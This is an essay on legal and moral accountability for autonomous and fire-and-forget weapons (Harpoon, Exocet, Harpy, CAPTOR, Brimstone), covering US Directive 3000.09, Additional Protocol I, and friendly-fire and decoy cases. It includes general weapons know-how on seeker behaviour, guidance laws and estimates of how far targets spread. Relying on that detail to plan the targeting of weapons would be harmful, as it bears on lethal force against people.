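# Accountability for fire-and-forget missiles, loitering munitions and mines, and what it implies for AI agents

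## Missiles, loitering munitions and mines: how they work and what accountability means

For more than a century, armed forces have used weapons that complete an attack after the person who activated them can no longer see or steer them. A fire-and-forget missile is a guided weapon that needs no input from its launcher after firing. A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area until an operator or its own sensors find a target, then dives on it. A mine stays where it was laid until a ship, vehicle or person sets it off. Each of these weapons has a release, the moment when a person launches, lays or starts it, after which nobody approves its individual actions.

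If such a weapon hits a fishing boat, who is accountable? The officer who fired it did not choose the boat, and the engineer who programmed its sensor did not know the boat existed. The same question arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. Some of them hand parts of the task to other agents, called subagents. A company may tell an agent to order supplies and learn only afterwards whom it paid. Soldiers, treaty negotiators and judges have worked on the military version of the problem for much longer. Their answers depend on technical details, mostly on how much about the attack the person launching the weapon had settled at release.

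### From release to impact

Unlike an unguided rocket, a homing missile can change course in the air because it carries a seeker, the sensor and processing that detect a target and steer towards it. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, divides a typical flight into three phases. During boost, a rocket motor brings the missile up to speed. In midcourse, the missile flies towards the target's expected position, sometimes with corrections from outside. In the terminal phase, which begins between tens of seconds and a few seconds before impact, the seeker guides the missile.

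The Harpoon is an American anti-ship missile that entered service in 1977. According to the reference page *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, the launching ship or aircraft supplies an expected target position, and the missile flies low over the sea with its radar off until it is a preset distance from that position. The radar then switches on, scans for a ship and locks on to what it finds. Early versions then climb steeply to about 1,800 metres and dive, and a delayed fuze sets off the warhead after impact. If the radar finds nothing, the missile destroys itself. A crew that knows only the enemy's direction can fire along that bearing, and the radar then scans from the start, 45 degrees to either side of the flight path.

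The expected position is always somewhat wrong. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) attributes the error to imprecise knowledge of where the target was, its movement since then, and drift in the missile's navigation. At Mach 0.85, for example, a Harpoon needs about eight minutes to cover 140 kilometres, its range from a surface launcher. A warship travelling at 30 knots can move 7.4 kilometres in any direction in that time, so it may be anywhere in a circle of roughly 170 square kilometres, which may also contain other vessels, such as a ferry. The crew can narrow the search by having the missile's radar switch on late, but then they need a more accurate initial fix on the target.

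Weapons differ considerably in what they do when a seeker detects several objects. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two missiles that compare what they detect with stored signatures. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles with high-resolution radar and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile identifies a ship's class by comparing an infrared image with a library of silhouettes and three-dimensional models. Its maker, Kongsberg, estimates that the chance of it attacking a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero. How such missiles rank several valid targets is secret, according to SIPRI, but an investigator would badly want to know it after a mishap.

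Steering, by contrast, is public and fairly simple. Many missiles use a rule that engineers call proportional navigation:

$$a = N V_c \dot{\lambda}$$

Here $a$ is the sideways acceleration the guidance system commands, $V_c$ is the speed at which the missile and target approach each other, $\dot{\lambda}$ is the rate at which the line of sight between them rotates, and $N$ is a constant greater than 2. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance keeps shrinking, the two are on a collision course. With a closing speed of 300 metres per second, a line of sight rotating at 0.01 radians per second and $N$ set to 4, the commanded acceleration is 12 metres per second squared, a little over 1 g. No term in the equation represents what the target is. A missile that has locked on to a ferry will steer into it as accurately as into a frigate, so any protection for the ferry has to come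 earlier, from the crew's settings or from how the seeker selects a target.

### Lock-on and semi-active homing

With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking the object when the missile leaves the rail, so the crew can check that it is the right target. With lock-on after launch, the seeker first acquires its target in flight. The crew predicts what the seeker will find, and nobody confirms what it picks up. Armed forces accept this because an aircraft can carry the missile inside its fuselage, which preserves the aircraft's stealth, and because the missile can fly further than its seeker can detect. Lock-on after launch added about a third to the range of the AIM-9X Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile.

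Semi-active homing keeps the launching side involved for longer. Somebody holds a radar or laser beam on the target, and the seeker follows the reflected energy. In Palumbo's words, the source of the beam is "largely responsible for target selection". A ship's illuminating radar cannot serve another engagement while the missile depends on it. The American SM-2 reduces this burden by needing the beam only for the last few seconds of flight. The dependence helps accountability because whoever holds the beam on a target can also take it off. An inquiry can ask that person why they did not, but the question makes little sense for a crew whose missile needed nothing more from them after launch.

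### Loitering munitions and mines

The crew of a loitering munition assigns it an area to search. SIPRI gives endurance figures from ten minutes, for a small American model, to nine hours, for a large Israeli one. Most types have a remote operator, but some, chiefly those that hunt air-defence radars, such as the Israeli Harpy, can find and attack a target without supervision. Watts and Bode (2023) report in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang can stay in the air for five hours and can possibly attack radars on prespecified frequencies without direct human supervision. According to media reports they cite, it can break off an attack when the radar goes silent and return to circling. A single launch could therefore lead to several attacks that the munition starts and abandons, without anyone having ordered each one. Watts and Bode worked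 from brochures, press reports and other open sources, and they caution that they cannot tell whether armed forces use the autonomous features they list.

A mine stays in place until a target comes to it. The simplest sea mine explodes when any ship's hull touches it. The CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was much more selective. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes a torpedo in a capsule on a deep-sea anchor, with an upward-looking sonar that listened for submarines and filtered out surface ships. When the sonar picked up a hostile submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed in by itself. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, considers the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low because the sonar was selective, there were no civilian objects at those depths, and friendly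 submarines would know where the minefields lay and avoid them. This reasoning is persuasive for CAPTOR in deep water, but it would not apply to a mine in a shipping lane.

At release, then, the human has fixed quite different things from one type to the next:

| Device | Object | Place | Time | Class of target | What the device settles later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-active missile | Yes, by pointing the beam | Wherever the object goes within range | Flight time | Follows from the object | Steering only; the launching side can still remove the beam |
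| Fire-and-forget missile, lock-on before launch | Yes | Wherever the object goes within range | Flight time | Follows from the object | Steering and exact point of impact |
| Fire-and-forget missile, lock-on after launch (Harpoon) | Intended, but the seeker has yet to find it | Expected position or bearing, with a switch-on distance | Until self-destruction or the end of its fuel | Ships | Which ship |
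| Area-search missile (Brimstone) | No | Assigned area | Flight time | Armoured vehicles | Which vehicle, if any |
| Loitering munition with an operator | No | Assigned area | Minutes to hours | Set by the operator's orders | Flight path; the operator picks the target |
| Loitering munition without an operator | No | Assigned area | Up to nine hours | Radars on preset frequencies | Which radar, and when |
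| Contact mine | No | Exact spot | Open-ended, unless it has a timer | None | Which hull, and when |
| CAPTOR mine | No | Exact spot, plus the torpedo's reach | Open-ended | Submarines with a hostile sound signature | Which submarine, and when |

From about halfway down the table, a human no longer chooses the individual target, so limits on place, time and class of target have to make up for it. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, makes its main distinction at about the same point, between weapons whose targets a human has selected and weapons that select their own. The Harpoon is hard to classify this way because its crew selects a ship, but the seeker may find a different one.

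### From Fido to the present

The Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, first saw combat in May 1943. According to Work, it was the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in the engagement itself. German submarines had put to sea with an acoustic torpedo two months earlier. An aircraft dropped Fido into the water near a submarine. The torpedo circled at a preset depth, detected sound through four hydrophones, and turned towards any 24-kilohertz sound above a set loudness. To protect surface ships, the designers made it return to circling whenever it rose above a depth of about 12 metres. Its battery lasted around ten minutes. So the weapon already had a limit on the class of target, which needed only a depth control, and a limit on time, which needed only the battery. Allied aircraft launched 204 of them at submarines and sank 37.

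The Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb, followed in April 1945, when US Navy crews began using it against Japanese ships. Its predecessor, the Pelican, used semi-active homing and never got past trials. For the Bat, engineers added a radar transmitter to the same airframe, so the launching aircraft had no part in the attack after release. Close to shore, echoes from the land often confused the Bat's radar.

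After the war such weapons multiplied. Work's list includes the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which first saw combat in 1958, the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War and the satellite-guided weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. He counts them all as fire-and-forget, but the term fits laser-guided bombs only loosely, because somebody has to keep the laser on the target. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s could do more on its own. If it found no ship at the end of its flight, it flew a search pattern over all the water the ship could have reached since launch. The Navy never fired it in combat and later retired it. In Iraq in 2003, US forces used the CBU-105, a dispenser that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition picks out a vehicle by itself.

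Israel pioneered loitering munitions in the late 1980s. The United States also developed and successfully tested one, the LOCAAS, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but it never entered service. Work says this was because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. SIPRI also mentions technical and cost problems with LOCAAS and similar projects, and a reported reluctance in the US Air Force to own a weapon it could not control at all times. As of 2017, SIPRI could identify only four operational loitering munitions able to find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli.

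The 1977 Harpoon missile had no two-way data link and no option to abort the mission. The version that reached the US fleet in 2017 has both, so missiles have not become steadily more independent of the launcher.

In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons declared that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but governments have not turned this principle into a treaty. On 20 November 2026, delegates at the convention's review conference in Geneva could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The conference gave an expert group until 2028 to go on drafting rules and left it to the group to recommend whether they should be legally binding.

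### Four forms of accountability

Work holds that persons must comply with the law of war, and that "only they are accountable for their determinations and decisions". That rules out blaming the missile but doesn't settle which person is accountable, to whom, and with what consequence. People who disagree about accountability for these weapons are often talking about different procedures, of which four matter here.

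Military discipline is an armed force's own response to a member who disobeyed an order or failed in a duty. A superior can reprimand the person, cut their pay or remove them from command. More serious cases go to a court martial, where discipline overlaps with criminal law. A member can be disciplined for carelessness alone, and no one needs to have been harmed.

Criminal guilt falls on a specific person, and a court must normally find a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. For war crimes, the required state of mind is usually intent or knowledge. Ordinary criminal law in many countries also punishes recklessness and gross negligence. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes can also be guilty.

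State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for and repair wrongful acts attributable to it. What soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even when they exceed their orders. A finding of state responsibility does not send anyone to prison. It requires that the state breached an obligation, and a terrible outcome alone does not prove a breach.

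Civil damages are money that an injured person or a bereaved family wins by suing the maker, the state or an individual. The claimant typically has to prove negligence or a defective product, but to a lower standard than in a criminal court. Governments have immunities that often stop such claims before a court looks at the facts. They sometimes make an ex gratia payment instead, which is money paid without admitting liability.

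An invented case shows how much these can differ. A navy at war fires a lock-on-after-launch missile at an enemy frigate. Standing orders require a check of merchant traffic before every launch, but the weapons officer is in a hurry and skips it. A neutral freighter is crossing the search area. The seeker's manufacturer had found a flaw during testing and told nobody. Because of that flaw, the software classifies the freighter as a frigate, and the missile hits it and kills six of the crew.

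The officer loses his post for skipping the check, and would have lost it even if the missile had hit the frigate. A war crimes prosecutor probably drops the case because the officer honestly believed that only the enemy lay ahead, though some national courts might consider manslaughter. The navy's state probably owes reparation to the freighter's flag state because the navy failed to take an easy precaution, and the officer's disobedience does not excuse the state. The families' suit against the navy may fail because the deaths occurred in combat. Their suit against the missile's maker looks much stronger, unless the court extends the government's protection from lawsuits to its suppliers, as some American courts have done.

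Small changes to the facts can change some of these answers and not others. Suppose the officer made the check, but the freighter did not show up because it had switched off its position transmitter. Then there is nothing to discipline him for and probably no breach by the state, but the case against the maker is as strong as before. Or suppose he saw the freighter, knew what it was, and fired expecting to hit it. Then he faces a serious criminal charge, to which the flaw in the seeker hardly matters. Finally, suppose he made the check, the freighter did not show up, and the seeker worked exactly as specified, but the two ships looked alike on its radar. Then it may well be that nobody is disciplined, convicted or ordered to pay anything for the six deaths.

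## Fire-and-forget missiles and the decision to launch

The weapons officer in the freighter example could have prevented the six deaths only before he fired. Armed forces and their lawyers therefore treat the launch of a guided missile as the attack, so whoever decides to launch must first verify the target and take precautions. If the missile hits the wrong target, investigators ask what the people who launched it knew or could have found out at the time.

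### Why the launch counts as the attack

The rule rests mostly on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep incidental harm to civilians as low as feasible. They must not attack if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

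For a missile that needs no further input, the argument goes like this:

1. An attack is an act of violence against the adversary.
2. Firing the missile is such an act, and it is the last thing any person does in that attack.
3. People who decide on an attack must verify the target and take precautions.
4. Only people can have these duties. A missile cannot.
5. So the people who decide to fire must do all of this before they fire, and they must take into account what the missile may do afterwards.

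The official American position, set out in the Pentagon's main legal handbook, the *Law of War Manual*, is that only people have legal duties, because an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. The user must therefore not fire when the expected civilian harm would be excessive, but the law does not require the weapon to work out whether its target is military, even if its software can make factual determinations. The manual adds that a user's duty to take precautions may become more demanding as a weapon's autonomous functions become more sophisticated. Possible precautions include monitoring the weapon or building in a timer that deactivates it.

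The claim that firing is the last human act, and so the whole of the attack, is easier to dispute. Article 49 does not specify when an attack begins or ends, and one could argue that it begins only when the seeker locks on to something. But the duties in Article 57 fall on people who plan and decide, and nobody decides anything at lock-on. If the attack began then, the duties would apply when no one could carry them out. This is probably the best reason for treating the launch as the attack, although it rests on consequences rather than the treaty's wording.

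The standard is looser at sea. Most of Article 57 covers attacks that may harm civilians on land. For fighting between ships or aircraft, it requires only "all reasonable precautions", in line with the older law of naval and air warfare. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its manual also requires feasible precautions.

Courts judge such decisions by what the person knew at the time. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge. The judges thought he might have been wrong about the military need, but found that the situation as it appeared to him could justify an honest decision. The same reasoning protects a missile crew who checked properly and were unlucky, but not a crew who skipped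 the check, because they could have known more.

### How Directive 3000.09 classifies missiles

The American military turned this reasoning into a procedure. The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Work explains that a human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target after a human has activated it.

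The directive classifies borderline cases such as the Harpoon by how the crew uses the missile. Fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the space it can search when it switches on. A crew can keep other ships out of the basket by getting a fresh position fix, switching the seeker on late, or choosing an approach that avoids merchant traffic.

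This makes the classification depend partly on how the crew uses the missile. A Harpoon fired at a lone frigate in the open ocean fits the category well, but the same missile fired along a bearing into a crowded strait fits it poorly. The directive also sets no minimum probability, so "maximize" could mean 99 percent in empty water and 40 percent in a busy shipping lane, if 40 percent is the best the crew can do.

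The definition of a target group is stricter. It includes a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, but not a general class of targets or a specific model of tank. An operator who launches a missile to search a valley for "armoured vehicles" has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

The review a weapon needs depends largely on how it is classified. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. Purely semi-autonomous weapons need only go through the ordinary acquisition process. Commanders must get new permission to use a weapon outside its approved category. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Congress has since included a section on notification of such waivers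 in the defence act for 2026, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser or a wire. The exclusion of mines is awkward because the CAPTOR mine, which Work counts as an autonomous weapon, fits the directive's own definition almost exactly. The main American policy on autonomous weapons therefore excludes the devices that may wait longest without supervision.

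People remain responsible for the use of these weapons. The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate them to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This covers commanders as well as operators, but the directive has no rule for dividing blame between them. It is also an internal policy, so a bereaved family could not sue under it.

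Officials sometimes get the policy wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command rather than the software. The statement is right about responsibility but wrong about the loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in his account an informed decision before the weapon is used can satisfy that, even if nobody supervises the missile in flight.

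The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Previously the directive had come up for review once a decade, like other Pentagon directives. The memorandum demands both faster adoption of AI and AI systems that respect the chain of command. In the week of the deadline, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the update as still to be done. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

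### The Exocets that hit the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard jets approached a British naval group north-east of the islands. The Argentine navy wanted to sink an aircraft carrier. The pilots picked up ships on their radar, fired one Exocet each from long range and turned for home. Like a Harpoon, an Exocet of this type switches on its own radar only for the last part of the flight.

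British warships fired chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that produce false radar echoes. By most British accounts, the chaff drew the missiles away from the warships. The missiles then flew on, and their seekers locked onto the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. It had no decoys. Twelve men died, and the burnt-out ship later sank under tow. Three heavy-lift Chinook helicopters went down with it, which is one reason British troops crossed much of East Falkland on foot.

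The attack was almost certainly lawful, even though nobody on the Argentine side had chosen this ship. Neither country was a party to Additional Protocol I in 1982, so the older law of naval warfare applied. A merchant ship that carries military helicopters and sails with a war fleet is a military objective. Britain had also declared a 200-nautical-mile exclusion zone around the islands, so ordinary merchant traffic was scarce, and the hospital ships had a neutral area further north. The pilots could not know which ship their missiles would hit, but they had good reason to expect that it would be a lawful target.

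Under today's American directive the case would look much the same. The Atlantic Conveyor would count as a selected target if the pilots had selected the naval group as "a particular flotilla", but not if they had selected only the carrier. The Department of Defense lists decoys among the causes of weapon "failure", along with software errors and jamming, so a decoyed missile counts as a foreseeable problem that designers and crews have to plan for. That seems right, because by late May 1982 both sides knew that ships used chaff against Exocets, and a pilot who fires at a defended ship can expect the missile to end up somewhere else.

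This matters most when there are civilians nearby. Suppose a neutral liner had been a few kilometres behind the British ships and the pilots had known it. Aiming at the carrier would not have excused them for ignoring the liner, since a decoyed missile might well have hit it. The launch rule would have required them to consider every ship the seeker could reach if the enemy's countermeasures worked.

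### The Black Hawks over Iraq

In the Falklands, the pilots left the final choice of ship to the missile's seeker. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew close enough to look at their targets themselves, but still misidentified them.

The pilots were patrolling a zone where the United States and its allies prohibited Iraqi flights, and they believed they were the first allied aircraft in it that morning. Their radar showed two slow, low-flying aircraft. The F-15s sent electronic signals that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but they got no reliable reply, in part because the helicopters were transmitting the code for flights outside the zone. The lead pilot then flew past for a visual check and reported Soviet-made Hind helicopters, which Iraq used. His wingman also made a pass and did not contradict him, but later testified that he had not positively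 identified the helicopters.

The aircraft were US Army Black Hawks carrying officers and officials from several countries. Their external fuel tanks changed their outline. The lead pilot fired a radar-guided AIM-120 at one, and the wingman fired a heat-seeking Sidewinder at the other. Both missiles hit their intended targets, destroying the helicopters and killing all 26 people on board.

The case supports the view that the important decision comes before launch. A better seeker, an abort button or a limit on flight time would not have helped, because the pilots intended to hit those two helicopters. But the case also makes it harder to argue that one person makes this decision. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled the zone's air traffic, had tracked the Black Hawks as friendly earlier that morning but did not warn the fighters. Planners had also coordinated the Army's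 helicopter flights poorly with the Air Force's fighter patrols. The pilots had the duty to verify their targets, but other people had much of the information they needed to do it.

The Air Force charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but dropped the case after a preliminary hearing. The lead pilot testified under immunity. Only Captain Jim Wang, the senior director of the AWACS crew, faced a court martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty in 1995. After public criticism, the Air Force's chief of staff imposed administrative penalties, which included taking both pilots off flying duties for at least three years.

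Under the rule, it was clear when the failure happened, but no one was convicted. The pilots could blame the AWACS crew for staying silent, and Wang could blame the pilots, who had looked at the helicopters themselves. Perhaps no single person's carelessness was bad enough for a criminal court, even though their combined carelessness killed 26 people.

Friendly fire is also an issue in the current revision of the directive. In June 2026 the American senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new version would prevent such incidents with autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations (Gallego 2026). He worried that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that allies might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. Such an adversary would be doing more than the British did with their chaff, because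 it would choose which ship or aircraft the missile hit.

Human checks before launch do not always prevent mistakes. Work cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan in which target misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those mistakes. He takes this as an argument for better automatic recognition, which is fair only if the machine makes fewer errors than the operator and its errors do not add to the operator's.

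### Two weapons that changed

If the people who launch a missile must answer for what it hits, they will be wary of missiles whose targets they cannot predict. This wariness seems to have affected the weapon itself in two cases, though the evidence is better for one than the other.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile could fly about 450 kilometres, roughly three times as far as a surface-launched Harpoon. At about 880 kilometres an hour, the flight took half an hour. A ship travelling at 30 knots can move 28 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of some 2,500 square kilometres. That is about fifteen times the area for the Harpoon. The missile could search the whole area by itself, but its radar could not reliably distinguish a Soviet cruiser from a large merchant ship.

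The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s. Work gives no reason. Naval writers usually point to the difficulty of knowing what the missile would find after such a long flight, which is plausible given the numbers. But the Soviet fleet, its intended target, was also disappearing as a threat, and the Navy wanted more Tomahawks for attacks on land, so it converted anti-ship missiles to that role. Fear of hitting the wrong ship was probably one reason among several. The LOCAAS loitering munition is a clearer example of a weapon rejected for this kind of reason, since Pentagon leaders declined to field it because of the risk of unintended attacks.

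British planners conceived Brimstone during the Cold War to stop columns of Soviet tanks. An aircraft would release several missiles at once, and each would use its radar to find an armoured vehicle. That made sense on a battlefield where nearly everything large and metallic belonged to the enemy. In Afghanistan, British crews were looking for one pickup truck among many, often near houses or friendly troops. The missile's stored tank signatures were of little use there, and the rules of engagement required a person to pick out the specific target.

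In 2008 the Royal Air Force therefore began adding a laser seeker under an urgent wartime programme. The resulting Dual-Mode Brimstone can use semi-active homing, in which the crew or a soldier on the ground keeps a laser on one vehicle. If a child walks up to the vehicle, that person can move the beam away. But someone has to keep the target in sight until impact, a requirement the original design was meant to avoid.

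Brimstone could fall into any of three American categories, depending on how it is used. In laser mode it would probably be outside the directive, because an operator guides the missile. If the crew used radar mode against a tank formation they had already found, it would be semi-autonomous. If they used the same mode to search an area for any armoured vehicle, it would be autonomous. The directive does not bind Britain, but British crews in Afghanistan had reached a similar conclusion in practice. They could not properly select a target by describing its type, because the description fitted too many vehicles or none.

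### What the launcher cannot know

One objection to this is that the person who launches the missile may be deciding very little if they cannot know what its seeker will find. On this view, they authorise an attack on whatever the seeker finds, and it is inaccurate to say that they select a target.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. The formation is a "specific target group", so on paper the weapons are semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, and they break the law of war in the process, it is unclear whether the commander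 who approved the original target can be held responsible, because the tanks were no longer a group by then.

The usual reply is that people who launch weapons have never had complete knowledge. An artillery crew firing at a crossroads twenty kilometres away cannot see who is driving up to it, but is still considered responsible for the shells. Horowitz extends this argument to a future air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision and cannot be overruled after launch. In his view, the more advanced seeker does not change who is accountable, because a commander has still authorised the use of force and an operator has still fired the missile, as with today's AIM-120.

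Horowitz shows that a person will always have decided to launch, but he doesn't answer the objection that this person may not have known enough to decide well. A better reply starts from Article 57, which already deals with uncertainty. It requires people who plan an attack to consider what they can expect it to do, and they can form an expectation without knowing which object the seeker will find.

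A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that merchant ships are scattered at random over the sea with an average density of $\rho$ per square kilometre, and that the seeker may search an area $A$. The chance that no merchant ship is inside that area is

$$P = e^{-\rho A}$$

If there is one civilian ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the 170 square kilometres covered by a long-range Harpoon shot will be free of bystanders about 84 percent of the time, and the 2,500 square kilometres covered by a Tomahawk shot about 8 percent of the time. These figures are rough, because real traffic bunches in lanes and a good seeker may reject some of the wrong ships, but a captain with a traffic report can make this kind of estimate before firing. In the Harpoon case, the captain has to weigh the risk to bystanders against the reasons to fire, and a closer look at the area may improve the odds. A captain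 firing the Tomahawk should expect civilian ships within its reach and has a strong reason not to fire unless the seeker can reliably tell them apart. Not knowing which ships the missile might hit does not excuse a captain who fires anyway, because that uncertainty was the reason not to fire.

This reply works for missiles because their flights are short and the sea and sky are fairly empty. Horowitz concedes that "cleaner" battlefields suit autonomous weapons better, and that an autonomous tank, which might meet many kinds of people and objects on the ground, would need far more human oversight. The case of the scattered tanks falls between these two. The brigade commander could have foreseen that a formation under threat would disperse, and could have ordered the drones to break off if it did. Without such an order, the commander seems responsible for the risk of an open-ended hunt, though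 perhaps not for a particular crime committed during it. Orders about where, when and what a weapon may attack matter far more when it can search for hours.

The argument also depends on nobody being able to intervene after launch, which is becoming less true. Article 57 requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The crew of a 1977 Harpoon could not do this after launch, but the crew of the 2017 version can. If the newer missile's crew see a ferry enter the search area three minutes after launch and do nothing, they can no longer defend themselves by showing that the water was clear when they fired.

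## Loitering munitions and limits on time, area and target

A commander who launches a loitering munition may not know of any particular target. For example, an air force might send one over a coastal plain because enemy radars usually come on there during the day, without knowing which radar it will hit or whether it will find one. The launch still counts as the attack, so the people behind it have to take precautions, but they cannot verify an object they know nothing about. They can only decide what kinds of object the munition may attack, where it may search and for how long, and they have to answer for those choices if something goes wrong.

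Several people may help set these limits. Intelligence analysts compile the list of radar signals, a planner draws the search area, and a commander approves the launch. The length of the search may depend on a timer or just on how much fuel the munition carries. If the munition destroys the radar of a civilian airport, an investigator would want to know whether the list was too broad, whether the planner had noticed the airport, and what the commander knew about the list and the airport.

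A tight limit on time, area or target can make up for a loose limit on another. The CAPTOR mine waited a long time for a target, but this was offset by its narrow target class and its placement in deep water. A munition that searches a town would need a much shorter search time or a much narrower target description to be as safe as the CAPTOR.

The description also has to stay true until the munition strikes. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A crew that fires a missile at the bus is relying on information a few minutes old,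 but a munition that searches for hours might find the bus long after the soldiers got off.

### The HARM and the Harpy

The American HARM is an anti-radiation missile that, like the Harpy, homes in on radar transmissions. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre gives the HARM about four and a half minutes to search and a range of at least 90 kilometres. He gives the Harpy two and a half hours, about 33 times as long, and a range of 500 kilometres, between five and six times as far. SIPRI gives nine hours for a large Israeli model, about 120 times as long as the HARM has.

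Time and distance expose bystanders in different ways. The number of radars that a weapon can expect to come across is roughly

$$n = \rho w d + \nu a t$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of radars per square kilometre already transmitting, $w$ is the width of the strip the seeker covers, and $d$ is the distance flown. In the second term, $\nu$ is the rate at which new radars switch on per square kilometre, $a$ is the area the seeker covers at any moment, and $t$ is the search time. If the two weapons had identical seekers, the Harpy could sweep 5.6 times the area and so encounter up to 5.6 times as many radars that were already on at launch. It would encounter 33 times as many radars that switched on later, which nobody could have checked before launch.

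Suppose a friendly or civilian radar with a matching signal comes on within the seeker's view once every 50 hours on average. The chance of this happening is about 0.15 percent during the HARM's flight, about 5 percent during the Harpy's, and about 16 percent during a nine-hour search. A planner can reduce this chance by shortening the search, moving it away from airports and friendly units, or removing ambiguous signals from the list.

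The HARM's crew usually select a particular radar that they have detected, while the Harpy's crew select only a class of target. Under the American directive, the HARM would therefore normally be semi-autonomous and the Harpy autonomous. The HARM can still go astray despite its short flight. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, one crossed the border into Bulgaria and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, though nobody died.

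Military radars are a nearly ideal class of target because they remain military throughout the search and few civilians own anything that transmits like one. But a radar on a truck gives off the same signal in an empty field as it does next to an apartment block, and the Harpy's seeker detects only the signal. The defenders may be breaking the law if they park it next to the block, but the attackers still have to consider the people inside. Before launch, they can do this only by keeping towns out of the search area or by keeping the search short enough that they still know where the trucks are.

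### What the operator controls

Unlike the Harpy, most loitering munitions on sale today have an operator approve each strike, according to their makers. The operator watches through a two-way data link, authorises an attack on a target the system has found, and can call it off if the situation changes. If armies use them this way, accountability is much the same as for a missile locked on before launch, because a specific person chose the target and an investigator can ask what that person saw.

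Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined the claim by studying 24 types of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired. They used their own catalogue, compiled from open sources, and case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They found that sensors and automated targeting had made it less certain when, where and against whom these weapons use force. In their view, human control over specific targeting decisions may have become "more nominal than meaningful".

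An operator can approve a strike without being able to judge it. Bode and Watts point to research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to operators who know too little about the scene to doubt the target on their screen. Of the 24 types, 14 can target people and 18 are advertised as suitable for populated areas. The anti-personnel types can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A munition with a 50-kilometre range can reach any point in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres, which could include a large city and its suburbs.

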